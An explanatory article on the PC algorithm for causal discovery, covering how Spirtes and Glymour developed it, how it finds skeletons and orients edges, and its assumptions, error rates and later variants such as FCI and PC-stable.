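# The PC algorithm for causal discovery and Clark Glymour's part in it

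## How Spirtes and Glymour came to the algorithm

The PC algorithm is a causal discovery method that uses measurements collected without experiments to infer which variables could be direct causes of others. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in 1991, and PC stands for their first names. The output is a diagram in which arrows mark causes and plain lines mark connections whose direction the data don't determine. Such methods matter most where experiments are impossible or unethical. For example, it would be unethical to infect randomly chosen people with HIV to learn whether it causes AIDS.

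A correlation between two variables does not show what causes what. If people with yellowed fingers get lung cancer more often than others, the stain might cause the cancer, the cancer might cause the stain, or smoking might cause both. Measuring a third or fourth variable often helps, because different causal arrangements produce different patterns in the data. In *Computation and Causation*, his history of the work he did with Spirtes and Glymour, Richard Scheines argues that most statisticians and social scientists wrongly concluded from the two-variable case that causes could not be inferred from correlations, however many variables were measured.

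### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, relative to the variables considered. The graphs discussed here are directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs, which means that no series of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Two variables are adjacent if an edge joins them, whichever way it points. A causal graph gives rise to conditional independences in data. X and Y are independent given a set of variables S if, once S is known, X provides no further information about Y.

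Suppose that exposure to a virus causes infection and infection causes symptoms. Exposure and symptoms are then correlated, but among people who are all infected, knowing who was exposed does not help predict who has symptoms. This is a chain, X → Y → Z, and it makes X and Z dependent, but independent given Y. The same is true of the smoking example, X ← Y → Z, where smoking is the common cause of stained fingers and cancer. Stained fingers and cancer are correlated, but not among people with the same smoking habits. The independences alone therefore cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause, however much data is available.

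A collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves in the opposite way. The causes X and Z are independent but become dependent given their common effect, Y. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is dead or because its tank is empty. Across all cars the two faults are unrelated, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a dead battery more likely.

The computer scientists Verma and Pearl (1990) give the algebra in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. For a chain, the joint probability of the three variables is the product of P(x), P(y|x) and P(z|y). For a common cause, it is the product of P(y), P(x|y) and P(z|y). Since P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), either set of probabilities can be calculated from the other, and the two graphs fit the same distributions. For a collider, the product requires P(x), P(z) and P(y|x,z), which the probabilities for a chain or a common cause do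 not in general yield.

A rule called d-separation determines which independencies a larger graph implies. A set S blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no effects in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, the graph implies that X and Y are independent given S.

Many causal graphs can imply the same list of independences, and together they form an equivalence class. Verma and Pearl state that two causal graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. The skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed, and an unshielded collider is a triple X → Y ← Z in which X and Z are not adjacent. A single mixed graph can therefore represent the whole class, with arrows where all members agree on the direction and undirected edges elsewhere. The PC algorithm produces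 this graph, which was called a pattern in early texts and is now usually called a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph).

Inferring such a graph from data requires three assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. Under causal sufficiency, every common cause of the measured variables is also measured.

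An example from Scheines shows how purely observational data can reveal the direction of a causal arrow. Take four variables, A, B, X and Y. The data show that A and B are independent, that A and Y are independent given X, that B and Y are independent given X, and that there are no other independencies. A and B must then collide at X. The edge between X and Y cannot point at X, because A and Y would then also collide there and be dependent given X. So X causes Y. In this example the conclusion holds even without causal sufficiency, since an unmeasured common cause cannot explain the connection between X and Y.

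### The Tetrad project

Glymour's interest in the problem began with sociology. In *An Academic Biography*, a memoir he wrote at Carnegie Mellon University's request, he recalls reading papers by Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner while on leave from Princeton in the 1970s. The two sociologists had used statistical patterns to tell rival causal explanations apart in a few simple examples. Glymour wondered whether a computer program could find all the relevant patterns in any collection of data and work out which causal explanations could account for them. He calls this a silly idea that he was "too ignorant not to try". It grew out of a question he traces to his teens, about where the limits of possible knowledge lie and how to get closer to them.

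The patterns came from linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. In a linear chain X → Y → Z, the correlation between X and Z equals the correlation between X and Y multiplied by that between Y and Z, however strong the two effects are. At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman had used a pattern among four variables to argue for a single general intelligence. If one common cause explains all the correlations among W, X, Y and Z, then the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with that cause. So ρ(W,X)·ρ(Y,Z) = ρ(W,Y)·ρ(X,Z), because both sides multiply the same four numbers. The difference between the two products is called a tetrad difference, and here it is zero.

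Glymour recruited Kevin Kelly, Scheines and Spirtes, who were graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1982 the group lacked a general account of which causal graphs imply which tetrad constraints. Scheines recalls bringing a conjecture to Glymour's office two or three times a week. Glymour would answer with a complicated counterexample, and the two would work through the sums for most of an hour, getting a different result each time. After one especially long session, Glymour suggested that Scheines write a program to do the calculations. Scheines bought a book on Pascal, and Kelly later programmed the general case in LISP. By 1984 the group had an automatic procedure for correcting a linear model that the user supplied, but it could not yet start from data alone.

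That year Carnegie Mellon approached Glymour about founding a philosophy department. His students' graduation would have ended the project, and he writes that he took the job because it let him hire them. In 1987 the four published *Discovering Causal Structure*, which established when a linear causal graph implies a vanishing tetrad difference or a vanishing partial correlation, the linear counterpart of conditional independence. Scheines acknowledges that the theory covered only linear models without feedback, and only partial correlations that hold a single variable fixed.

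### From SGS to PC

The general theory came from computer science. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been developing Bayesian networks, which combine a directed acyclic graph with the probability of each variable given its parents in the graph. These networks let an AI system store and update uncertain beliefs efficiently. Pearl and his students had also worked out d-separation. When the Tetrad group came across this work in about 1988, they realized that their linear models were one kind of Bayesian network, and that d-separation was the link between causal structure and data they had been looking for.

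The link did not yet provide a search method. Allowing for feedback, Scheines counts 64 possible graphs among three variables and more than four sextillion among nine, so a program cannot try each in turn. In 1983 the statisticians Nanny Wermuth and Steffen Lauritzen gave a definition that can also serve as a search procedure, but it works only for small sets of variables and only if the user already knows their order in time.

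In 1989 Glymour and Spirtes proposed an algorithm that needs no such ordering. They published it with Scheines in 1990, and it is called SGS after their initials. It starts with an edge between every two variables, removes the edge between any pair that is independent given some set of other variables, and then looks for colliders. SGS is correct if the three assumptions hold and the independence judgements are right, but it must examine so many sets that it is unusable with more than a small number of variables.

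PC followed within about a year. It gives the same answer as SGS when every judgement of independence is correct, but needs far fewer tests because it looks for separating sets only among the current neighbours of the two variables. In their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, which became the standard account, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines date a first version to 1990. Spirtes and Glymour presented the algorithm in the *Social Science Computer Review* in 1991 as a method for sparse graphs (those with few edges per variable). They tried it on simulated data from a medical network of 37 variables.

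In their 1993 book, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also wrote that their larger aim was to return to the programme of the early statistician Udny Yule, who tried to infer causes from observational statistics. Ronald Fisher's doctrine that causal inference requires randomized experiments had largely displaced that programme. The three found it odd that statisticians told users of their methods that causal conclusions from non-experimental data were unwarranted, when those methods were used everywhere to justify such conclusions.

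### Credit and priority

Pearl's group and Glymour's worked on the same problem in the same years, and each used the other's results. In the 1993 book, Spirtes and colleagues write that Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), although not mainly about discovery, showed them how to connect conditional independence with causal structure in general. They credit Verma and Pearl with a more efficient version of SGS and with an improvement to PC's orientation step, which probably concerns colliders. To decide whether Y is a collider between X and Z, SGS searches through every set that contains Y. Verma and Pearl had replaced that search with one further test, based on the set already known to separate X and Z. PC only checks whether Y belongs to that set, which requires no further test.

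Verma and Pearl cite the 1990 SGS publication for a method of recovering a causal graph from data, and for its argument that accidental independences are vanishingly rare. They offer alternatives, including a faster variant that first links every two variables that remain dependent given all the others, then looks for separating sets only within the cliques of that network (groups of variables that are all linked to one another). They also say that when some variables are hidden, the SGS procedure finds many, but not all, of the causes that data can reveal. In their acknowledgement, they credit Glymour with posing the problem of when two models with unobserved variables are equivalent.

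In a later interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM* magazine, Glymour says that he, Spirtes and Scheines, not Pearl, created the causal interpretation of Bayesian networks and the first correct search algorithms for them. According to Glymour, Pearl denied that such graphs had a causal interpretation and seems to have changed his mind only after learning of Spirtes's discoveries. Glymour also says that Pearl did "wonderful, crucial" work.

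Pearl's own account supports the first half of this. In *The Book of Why*, written with Mackenzie, he confesses that when he developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s he considered causality "a subservient concept", a mental shorthand for probabilistic dependence. He blames his intoxication with the power of probability. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues give a different reason in *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, which is that Pearl doubted whether search could be reliable when unmeasured common causes might be at work. They are also more modest than Glymour is in the interview. They say that Pearl, Lauritzen, the statistician Terry Speed and others had put the pieces in place, and that Pearl and his students went on to make important contributions to the theory of causal estimation. They describe their own influence on Pearl as "some nudging".

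The record mostly favours Glymour on search algorithms. Verma and Pearl themselves, writing in June 1990, treat the SGS method as already proposed. But Pearl had published a causal search method with Rebane in 1987. *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data* showed how to recover a poly-tree, a graph in which at most one path connects any two variables, and how to direct as many of its branches as probability theory allows. SGS extended the search to acyclic graphs of any shape.

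It is harder to say who first interpreted the graphs causally. Rebane and Pearl were already writing about causal processes, whatever Pearl then took causality to be, and the biologist Sewall Wright had drawn causal arrows in his path diagrams half a century earlier. Glymour's group has a stronger claim to have stated explicit axioms connecting causal graphs to probabilities, and to have used such graphs to predict the effects of interventions. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value, one erases all arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Scheines dates the group's first coherent statement of this rule to 1989, and notes that the economist Trygve Haavelmo had anticipated it in 1943.

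Working from axioms suits Glymour's idea of what philosophy is for. He told Marshall that "Socratic" philosophy, which deals in definitions and counterexamples, has produced little compared with the "Euclidean" kind, which lays down axioms and investigates what follows. So his group worked without a definition of causation and asked what one could discover under stated assumptions. He describes his approach as automated, data-driven search for causal relations without complete experimental data, and says that he helped start it but that it is "scarcely my property".

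Glymour recalls in his memoir that he asked the university to help him and his collaborators patent the PC algorithm, but the response was dismissive. He writes that several commercial programs now use versions of it. He also recalls that the publisher's reviews of the 1993 book had been acceptable until one referee sent in a revised report urging rejection. The referee argued that the PC algorithm was obviously incorrect and could not produce the claimed results. The manuscript described the algorithm's two stages on successive pages, and Glymour concluded from the referee's reasons that he had not read the second page.

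## How the algorithm removes and orients edges

The PC algorithm first finds the skeleton of the causal graph and then works out the direction of as many edges as it can. Spirtes and colleagues set out the full procedure in their 1993 book:

1. Draw an undirected edge between every two variables. Set m, the number of variables to condition on, to zero.
2. Take each adjacent pair X and Y. Test whether X and Y are independent given m of X's other current neighbours, trying every such set, and do the same with Y's neighbours. At the first independence, delete the edge and record the set as the separating set of X and Y.
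3. Increase m by one and repeat step 2. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to make up a set.
4. For each triple X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not adjacent, look up the separating set of X and Z. If Y is not in it, orient the triple as X → Y ← Z.
5. Orient further edges by a few propagation rules, described below, until none of them applies.

### From the complete graph to the skeleton

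The book traces the procedure on a graph of five variables, in which A causes B, B causes both C and D, and C and D both cause E. For example, A could be exposure to a virus, B infection, C fever, D a cough and E a visit to the doctor. The algorithm has no access to this graph and works only from the independences among the variables, which for now are assumed to be correct.

| Variables conditioned on | Independences found | Edges deleted | Edges left |
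|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 10 |
| One | A and C, A and D, A and E, C and D, each given B | A – C, A – D, A – E, C – D | 6 |
| Two | B and E given C and D | B – E | 5 |

With no conditioning, all ten pairs are dependent. In nine of them, one variable causes the other, directly or indirectly. In the tenth, fever and coughing are both effects of infection. The next stage conditions on one variable at a time and removes four edges. Conditioning on infection makes exposure independent of the other three variables, because infection lies between them, and makes fever independent of coughing, because infection is their common cause.

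The algorithm removes the edge between infection and doctor's visits only when it conditions on both fever and coughing. Conditioning on just one of them leaves infection and visits dependent, because infection still acts through the other. B then has three neighbours and every other variable has fewer, so no sets of three are left to try. The five remaining edges are those of the true graph.

If the independence judgements are correct, the algorithm can find a separating set for every non-adjacent pair by searching only among neighbours. Suppose X and Y are not adjacent in the true graph. Because the graph has no cycles, at least one of them does not cause the other. Call that one X. By the causal Markov condition, X is independent of Y given X's direct causes. These causes are neighbours of X in the true graph, and they remain neighbours throughout the search because the algorithm never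 deletes a true edge when its judgements are correct. The algorithm cannot yet tell causes from effects, but it still finds a separating set because it tries every set of X's neighbours and every set of Y's.

### Finding the arrowheads

The algorithm then uses the separating sets it recorded while removing edges to identify colliders. By d-separation, a set that separates X and Z excludes Y if Y is a collider between them and includes Y otherwise, so one recorded set is enough to tell whether Y is a collider.

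The five-variable skeleton has six triples to check. B is in the middle of three of them, A – B – C, A – B – D and C – B – D. In each case the separating set for the outer two variables is {B}, so B is not a collider. The next two triples are B – C – E and B – D – E. The separating set for B and E contains both C and D, so neither is a collider. The last triple is C – E – D. The separating set for C and D is {B}, which does not contain E, so the algorithm orients the triple as C → E ← D.

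No other edge gets a direction. The edges A – B, B – C and B – D can point any way that does not create a collider at B, so at most one arrow can point into B. This leaves four possible causal graphs, which start from A, B, C and D respectively. The data therefore cannot determine whether exposure causes infection or infection causes exposure. Under the algorithm's assumptions, the data do show that fever and coughing are direct causes of doctor's visits. They also show that infection is a cause, because at least one of the edges B – C and B – D points away from B in each of the four graphs.

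In other graphs, the colliders determine the direction of further edges. The 1993 book has two propagation rules for this:

- If X → Y, the edge Y – Z has no direction, and X and Z are not adjacent, orient it as Y → Z. Otherwise Y would be a collider that step 4 had missed.
- If a series of arrows leads from X to Y and an undirected edge also joins them, orient that edge as X → Y. Otherwise the graph would contain a cycle.

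The first rule produces the arrow from X to Y in Scheines's four-variable example. Neither rule applies in the five-variable example, because the only arrows point at E, which has no undirected edges.

Spirtes and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm could leave an edge undirected when only one direction was possible. In *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, Meek (1995) added a third rule that orients these remaining edges. It orients X – Y as X → Y if two other variables, V and W, are not adjacent to each other, with X – V → Y and X – W → Y.

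The third rule is needed if, in the example, infection also leads people to the doctor directly, which adds an arrow B → E to the true graph. The algorithm keeps the edge B – E and again finds the collider C → E ← D, but the two 1993 rules leave B – E undirected. If the edge pointed from E to B, C and D would both have to point at B to avoid a cycle. Since C and D are not adjacent, this would create a collider at B, which the independences rule out. The third rule therefore orients the edge as B → E.

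Meek proved that if the skeleton and colliders are correct, applying the three rules repeatedly gives every direction that all members of the equivalence class share. The 1993 version was thus correct but sometimes oriented fewer edges than it could have.

Users often know some edge directions beforehand, for instance because one event came before another. In the five-variable example, knowing only that exposure precedes infection gives A → B. The first propagation rule then gives B → C and B → D, and only the true graph remains. A known time order also reduces the number of tests, because the algorithm need not condition on variables that occur later than the one whose neighbours it is using.

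Arrows supplied by the user can create arrangements that the three rules do not cover, so Meek added a fourth. It orients X – Y as X → Y if X – V → W → Y, X and W are adjacent, and V and Y are not. If Y pointed at X instead, X would have to point at V to avoid a new collider, and the arrows would form a cycle. Meek proved that the four rules find every direction that follows from the independences and the user's knowledge together. It follows that one can obtain a single causal graph from the output by choosing a direction for any undirected edge, applying the rules, and repeating. Meek's theorem confirms Verma and Pearl's conjecture that this never requires undoing a choice.

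### Testing for independence

In practice the algorithm judges each independence by running a statistical test on a sample. The search procedure is the same for every test, but Ni (2026) points out in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that the choice of test determines what kinds of data PC can handle.

The usual test is for variables that follow a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution, in which all relationships are linear. Two such variables are independent given a third exactly when their partial correlation is zero. This is the correlation that remains after removing what the third variable predicts about each of them. For A and C given B, it is

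r(AC|B) = [r(AC) − r(AB)·r(BC)] / √[(1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²)].

The numerator is the observed correlation between A and C minus the product that the chain A → B → C implies. To condition on more variables, one applies the formula repeatedly, adding one variable each time.

A sample partial correlation is almost never exactly zero, even if the true one is. The algorithm therefore uses a formula due to Ronald Fisher to convert it into a score:

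z = ½ · √(n − |S| − 3) · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Here n is the number of observations and |S| is the number of variables in the conditioning set. If the two variables are independent given S, the score z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. At a significance level α of 0.05, the algorithm keeps the edge if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 and deletes it otherwise.

Suppose 100 observations of the five variables give r(AB) = 0.6, r(BC) = 0.5 and r(AC) = 0.33. With no conditioning, z for A and C is about 3.4, so the algorithm keeps the edge A – C in the first round. A chain through B would imply a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, close to the observed 0.33. The partial correlation given B is 0.03 divided by 0.69, or about 0.04. Its z is about 0.4, so the algorithm deletes the edge and records B as the separating set.

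A deleted edge means only that the test found no clear dependence. With 100 observations and α at 0.05, the algorithm treats any plain correlation between about −0.20 and 0.20 as independence. With 1,000 observations, the range shrinks to about ±0.06. Lowering α widens the range, so the algorithm deletes more edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, note that α is the algorithm's only tuning parameter.

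Partial correlations can also be useful when the data are not Gaussian. Spirtes and colleagues point out that in a linear model a zero partial correlation still indicates d-separation, provided no effects cancel out. The search needs only the d-separations, so it can succeed even when zero partial correlation and conditional independence are not equivalent.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) surveys tests for other kinds of data. For categorical variables, the standard choices are the chi-squared test and the closely related G² test. Both divide the sample into groups that share values of the conditioning variables, and compare the counts in each group with those expected under independence. Each added conditioning variable multiplies the number of groups, so many soon contain few or no observations.

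Kernel tests can detect nonlinear relationships between continuous variables. They remove what the conditioning variables predict and then check for any remaining dependence. The best-known version takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, although faster approximations exist. Nearest-neighbour tests estimate how much information two variables share by comparing similar observations, but they are slow and need large samples. For a mix of continuous and categorical variables, one can fit a regression model with and without a variable and test whether including it improves the fit.

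No conditional independence test works for every kind of data. Averin and colleagues cite Shah and Peters (2020), who proved that if a test keeps its rate of false alarms below a set level for all continuous distributions, it can never detect a dependence more often than it raises false alarms. Every useful test must therefore assume something about the data. A more flexible test than Fisher's z still makes assumptions, though different ones, and is usually slower.

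### How many tests the algorithm needs

PC's main advantage over its predecessor, SGS, is speed. SGS can delete an edge as soon as it finds a separating set, but a true edge has none, so SGS must test every possible set before keeping that edge. In the five-variable example, that means eight sets for each of the five true edges. With 37 variables, it means 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, sets per true edge.

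PC avoids most of this work by starting with small sets and deleting edges as it goes. Each deletion leaves two variables with fewer neighbours, so PC has fewer sets to try later. Kalisch and Bühlmann show that if the most connected variable in the true graph has q neighbours, the largest sets PC tries contain q or q − 1 variables. In the five-variable example, q is 3, and PC never conditions on more than two variables.

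Spirtes and Glymour reported in 1991 that PC took under ten seconds on a workstation to process 20,000 simulated observations of their medical network, which has 37 variables and 46 edges. It misidentified fewer than 8% of the undirected edges and got 14% of the directions wrong. Linear relationships and a large sample made this a favourable case, but SGS would still have needed more than a trillion tests for the true edges alone.

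Small conditioning sets also make the tests more reliable. Spirtes and colleagues consider 37 variables with three possible values each. Testing whether two of them are independent given all the others would mean dividing the sample into 3³⁵ groups, or about 50 quadrillion, nearly all of them empty.

The 1993 book gives an upper bound on the number of tests. For p variables, none of which has more than k neighbours in the true graph, PC needs at most

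p(p − 1) · [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, k)]

tests, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first factor counts the ordered pairs of variables, and the second counts the conditioning sets of up to k variables. With 100 variables and k = 3, the bound is about 1.6 billion. With k = 6 it is about 12 trillion. For a fixed k, it grows roughly as p to the power k + 2, which is manageable if k is small, but it grows exponentially with k.

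The bound is loose. For the five-variable example it gives 300 tests, although only 80 distinct ones are possible. It assumes that no pair of variables has a separating set smaller than k, and for many values of p and k Spirtes and colleagues could not find such a graph. In practice they could recover sparse graphs of up to a hundred variables, and by 2007 Kalisch and Bühlmann's implementation could handle thousands. For larger problems, the book suggests capping the size of the conditioning sets, or testing the most weakly dependent pairs first to remove edges sooner. Claassen et al. show in *Learning Sparse Causal Models Is Not NP-Hard* that with k fixed the number of tests can stay polynomial even when some common causes are unmeasured, although the exponent rises to 2(k + 2).

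Since k depends on the most connected variable, one hub can make PC impractical even if the rest of the graph is sparse. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) found in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that PC would take too long on a simulated network of 100 genes with only 258 edges, because one gene directly regulated 76 others.

Their paper, published in March 2026, presents an algorithm that avoids this problem. It needs p^O(s) tests, or at most p to the power of some constant times s. Here s is the size of the largest group of variables in the CPDAG that are all joined to one another by undirected edges. This size is never more than k + 1 and is often much smaller. In the five-variable example s is 2, and it can also be 2 in a graph where one variable is adjacent to almost all the others.

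A new algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, needs fewer tests than PC because it finds causal order and edges together, whereas PC finds all the edges first. If this order were known, one test per pair would be enough, because X and a later variable Y are adjacent exactly when they are dependent given everything else that comes before Y. Greedy Ancestral Search builds up a set of variables that contains all the causes of its members. It sets a variable aside for later if, for example, conditioning on it makes two independent variables dependent, because that variable must then be a collider or an effect of one.

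Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that no algorithm based on independence tests can do much better. Any such algorithm needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests, or 2^Ω(s) in asymptotic notation. This is the number of subsets of the largest undirected group that leave out at least two of its members. Suppose an algorithm never conditions on one of these subsets, W, without also including other members of the group. Then a second causal graph, with one edge fewer, gives the same result on every test performed. One can construct it by ordering the group so that W comes just after the first variable, then deleting the edge from that variable to the one just after W. For a group of 20 variables, the minimum is more than a million tests. The exponent in the upper bound is still larger than in this lower bound, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of p.

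An algorithm that runs fewer tests can produce a less accurate graph. In simulations with 50 variables, the new algorithm was much faster than PC and more accurate on dense graphs, but less accurate on sparse ones. On a six-variable NASA data set on aircraft wing noise, it needed 46 tests, compared with 104 for PC. But only PC correctly showed that none of the other variables caused the wing's angle to the airflow, which the experimenters had set themselves.

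## What it assumes, how it errs and what later versions change

Spirtes and colleagues proved that PC's output represents the equivalence class of the true causal graph if that graph has no cycles and five premises hold:

1. Each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes (the causal Markov condition).
2. The data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies (faithfulness).
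3. The data include every common cause of the measured variables (causal sufficiency).
4. The same causal graph applies to every unit, for example every patient.
5. Every judgement of independence is correct.

They conceded that real data often fail to meet these conditions, but replied that most causal models in medicine and the social sciences need equally strong assumptions. This is a fair answer to people who already use such models, but it gives no reason to think the assumptions are true.

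### The causal Markov condition and faithfulness

One objection to the causal Markov condition adapts an example by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. In a game of pool, a cue ball strikes two other balls, and each may drop into a pocket. Even if we know the balls collided, learning that one dropped can make it more likely that the other did. Knowing the common cause therefore doesn't make its effects independent. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "collision" is too coarse a description, and that the effects would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum.

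The reply saves the principle, but PC's users often have only coarse measurements. Suppose a study records whether patients are infected but not how severely, and severity affects both fever and coughing. Fever and coughing then remain dependent given infection, so PC leaves a false edge between them.

Spirtes and colleagues see a more fundamental objection to the causal Markov condition in quantum mechanics. Some pairs of particles have properties that remain correlated at a distance. Experiments appear to rule out any common cause that would make these properties independent, unless influences can travel instantaneously. They answer that astronomers still compute orbits with classical physics, although it is literally false. They add that without the condition, a correlation between treatment and outcome in a randomized trial would never need a causal explanation, and experiments would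 be pointless. Their reply is strong for the large-scale systems that PC's users study.

Faithfulness fails when effects cancel out. In an example from Scheines, a higher tax rate increases tax revenue directly but also reduces economic activity, which lowers revenue. If the two effects cancel exactly, tax rate and revenue are independent even though one causes the other. PC then deletes the edge between them in its first round. Because the separating set is empty, and so does not contain economic activity, PC also draws arrows from both tax rate and revenue to economic activity, wrongly making revenue a cause of economic activity.

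Spirtes and colleagues proved that in linear models, the effect sizes that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, so the probability of exact cancellation is zero if effect sizes follow any smooth probability distribution.

But near-cancellation is enough to mislead a test. Suppose the direct effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is −0.45, which leaves a correlation of 0.05. With 1,000 observations and α at 0.05, PC treats this as independence and makes the same two mistakes. A correlation of 0.05 reaches the threshold at about 1,500 observations, but effects that cancel more closely need even more, so no single sample size is enough for every faithful graph.

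Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, checked how often this happens. They generated 1,000 random linear models with ten variables and compared the independences their tests found with those the true graphs implied. Apparent violations of faithfulness were very common, which agrees with earlier work by Uhler and colleagues (2013). The measure-zero result is therefore little reassurance when the sample is finite.

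### Hidden common causes and mixed populations

Spirtes and colleagues themselves call it "a common statistical fantasy" that researchers typically know their data to be free of hidden common causes. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chemist. Chemicals A and B react to form an intermediate, C, which turns into D. The chemist suspects that A and B also form D by a route that bypasses C, but can measure C but not control it. So the chemist checks whether A and D are still correlated among samples with the same amount of C. They are, and the chemist concludes that there is a second route.

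The reagents contain an impurity that affects both C and D. C is a collider between A and the impurity, so holding C fixed makes A and the impurity dependent. This makes A and D dependent too, even though there is no second route between them.

PC would make the same mistake. Without conditioning on C, A and D are dependent because A causes D through C. Conditioning on C makes them dependent through the impurity. No set of measured variables separates them, so PC wrongly draws an arrow from A to D, even though the hidden variable has no effect on A.

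To handle hidden common causes, the authors developed a second algorithm, which they "optimistically" named Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It begins like PC but then tests further conditioning sets, because with such causes a set that separates two variables may not lie among their neighbours. FCI also uses more kinds of edge. A double-headed arrow indicates a hidden common cause, and a circle at one end of an edge means the algorithm cannot determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. On the chemist's data, FCI would keep the edge between A and D but put a circle at A. The arrowhead at D would then mean only that D does not cause A.

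Allowing for hidden variables makes arrows harder to find. In *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, Colombo and Maathuis (2012) hid some variables in simulated data and ran a faster variant of FCI. This variant found a smaller share of the true arrows, and drew false ones more often, than versions of PC did when every variable was measured.

Mixed populations cause a related problem, which Yule described in 1903. Suppose that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, compared with 10% of mothers and daughters, and that nobody inherits it. Within each group, the parent's trait and the child's are independent. But in a pooled record with equal numbers of father-son and mother-daughter pairs, 43% of children whose parent has the trait also have it, compared with 30% of all children, so PC would connect parent and child.

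Spirtes and colleagues reply that sex is a common cause in this example, so the causal Markov condition still holds and the real problem is a missing variable. They also proved that in a linear model it is harmless for effects to be stronger in some people than in others, provided the graph is the same for everyone and the strengths vary independently of the other variables. A graph in which almost every variable is connected to every other can be a warning sign that the data mix groups with different causal structures. Spirtes and colleagues suspected such a mixture when PC returned a complete graph for six variables from a study of family background and occupational success in the United States.

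### Errors in finite samples

The significance level α is the rate at which a single test finds a dependence between variables that are in fact independent. It does not measure how many errors to expect in the output. If 100 variables had no causal connections and α were 0.05, the first round of tests would find a dependence by chance in about 250 of the 4,950 pairs. Later tests might remove some of these edges, but any that remained in the final graph would be false.

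PC can recover from some missed independences. If several sets separate two variables, it deletes the edge as soon as one test finds the independence, even if earlier tests missed it. True edges are more vulnerable, because a single wrong finding of independence deletes them. The chance of an error therefore depends on which tests PC runs, which in turn depends on the unknown graph. Spirtes and colleagues saw little hope of a formula for error rates and recommended estimating them by simulation.

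One mistake can also lead to others. In the earlier example, exposure causes infection, infection causes fever and coughing, and both symptoms cause doctor's visits. If a test wrongly removes the edge between fever and visits, PC no longer finds a collider at visits, so it leaves the edge between coughing and visits undirected and the output contains no arrows.

PC can draw arrows the wrong way even when every edge is right. Suppose exposure causes infection and infection causes fever, each with a correlation of 0.4. The correlation between exposure and fever is then about 0.16, which a test on a sample of 100 treats as independence. PC correctly deletes the edge between exposure and fever, but it records an empty separating set. Because infection is not in that set, PC draws an arrow from fever to infection.

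Simulations confirm that PC finds edges more reliably than arrows. The medical network that Spirtes and Glymour used in 1991 is called ALARM. The 1993 book reports further tests on it, with 10,000 observations per sample:

| Data | False edges | Missed edges | False arrowheads | Missed arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of ten samples | 0.06% | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5% |
| Categorical, first sample | 0% | 4.3% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
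| Categorical, second sample | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

Each percentage is the share of possible errors of that kind that PC made. In the linear tests, PC added about one false edge for every three graphs and missed about two true edges per graph. It also put an arrowhead on about one in six of the edge ends that should not have had one. The two categorical samples came from the same network, but their rates of false arrowheads differed by a factor of five.

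ALARM is sparse, with an average of 2.5 neighbours per variable. Spirtes and colleagues also tried random linear graphs of 10 and 50 variables, with 100 to 5,000 observations. PC rarely added false edges, but it missed many true ones when the graphs were dense. With an average of five neighbours per variable, the basic version, PC-1, missed over 30% of the edges even with 5,000 observations. With small samples, all the algorithms they tried tended to miss more than half the edges of such graphs.

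The older SGS algorithm made fewer false arrowheads than PC but missed more true ones. On sparse graphs of ten variables with at least 1,000 observations, its rate of false arrowheads was about 6%, compared with about 20% for PC, and its rate of missed arrowheads was about 20%, compared with 8% for PC. This is probably because SGS checks many sets before it accepts a collider, whereas PC relies on a single recorded set.

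### Order dependence and PC-stable

When some tests give wrong answers, PC's output can also depend on the order in which the user lists the variables. In Colombo and Maathuis's five-variable example, the true graph joins every pair except X1-X2 and X2-X4. X1 and X2 are independent, and X2 and X4 are independent given X1 and X3. Suppose the tests find both independences, but also wrongly find that X3 and X4 are independent given X1 and X5.

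If PC tests X2 and X4 first, it correctly deletes their edge and then makes one error, deleting X3 – X4. If it tests X3 and X4 first, it wrongly deletes their edge, so X3 is no longer a neighbour of X4, just as X1 is already no longer a neighbour of X2. Neither X2 nor X4 then has both X1 and X3 as neighbours, so PC never conditions on the two together, and the false edge X2 – X4 remains as a second error.

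PC-stable, Colombo and Maathuis's version, changes the search only by recording every variable's neighbours at the start of each round and using these lists until the round ends. Deleting an edge therefore doesn't affect the choice of conditioning sets until the next round. In the example, PC-stable deletes both edges in either order and makes only one error. The tests within a round no longer depend on each other, so several processors can run them in parallel.

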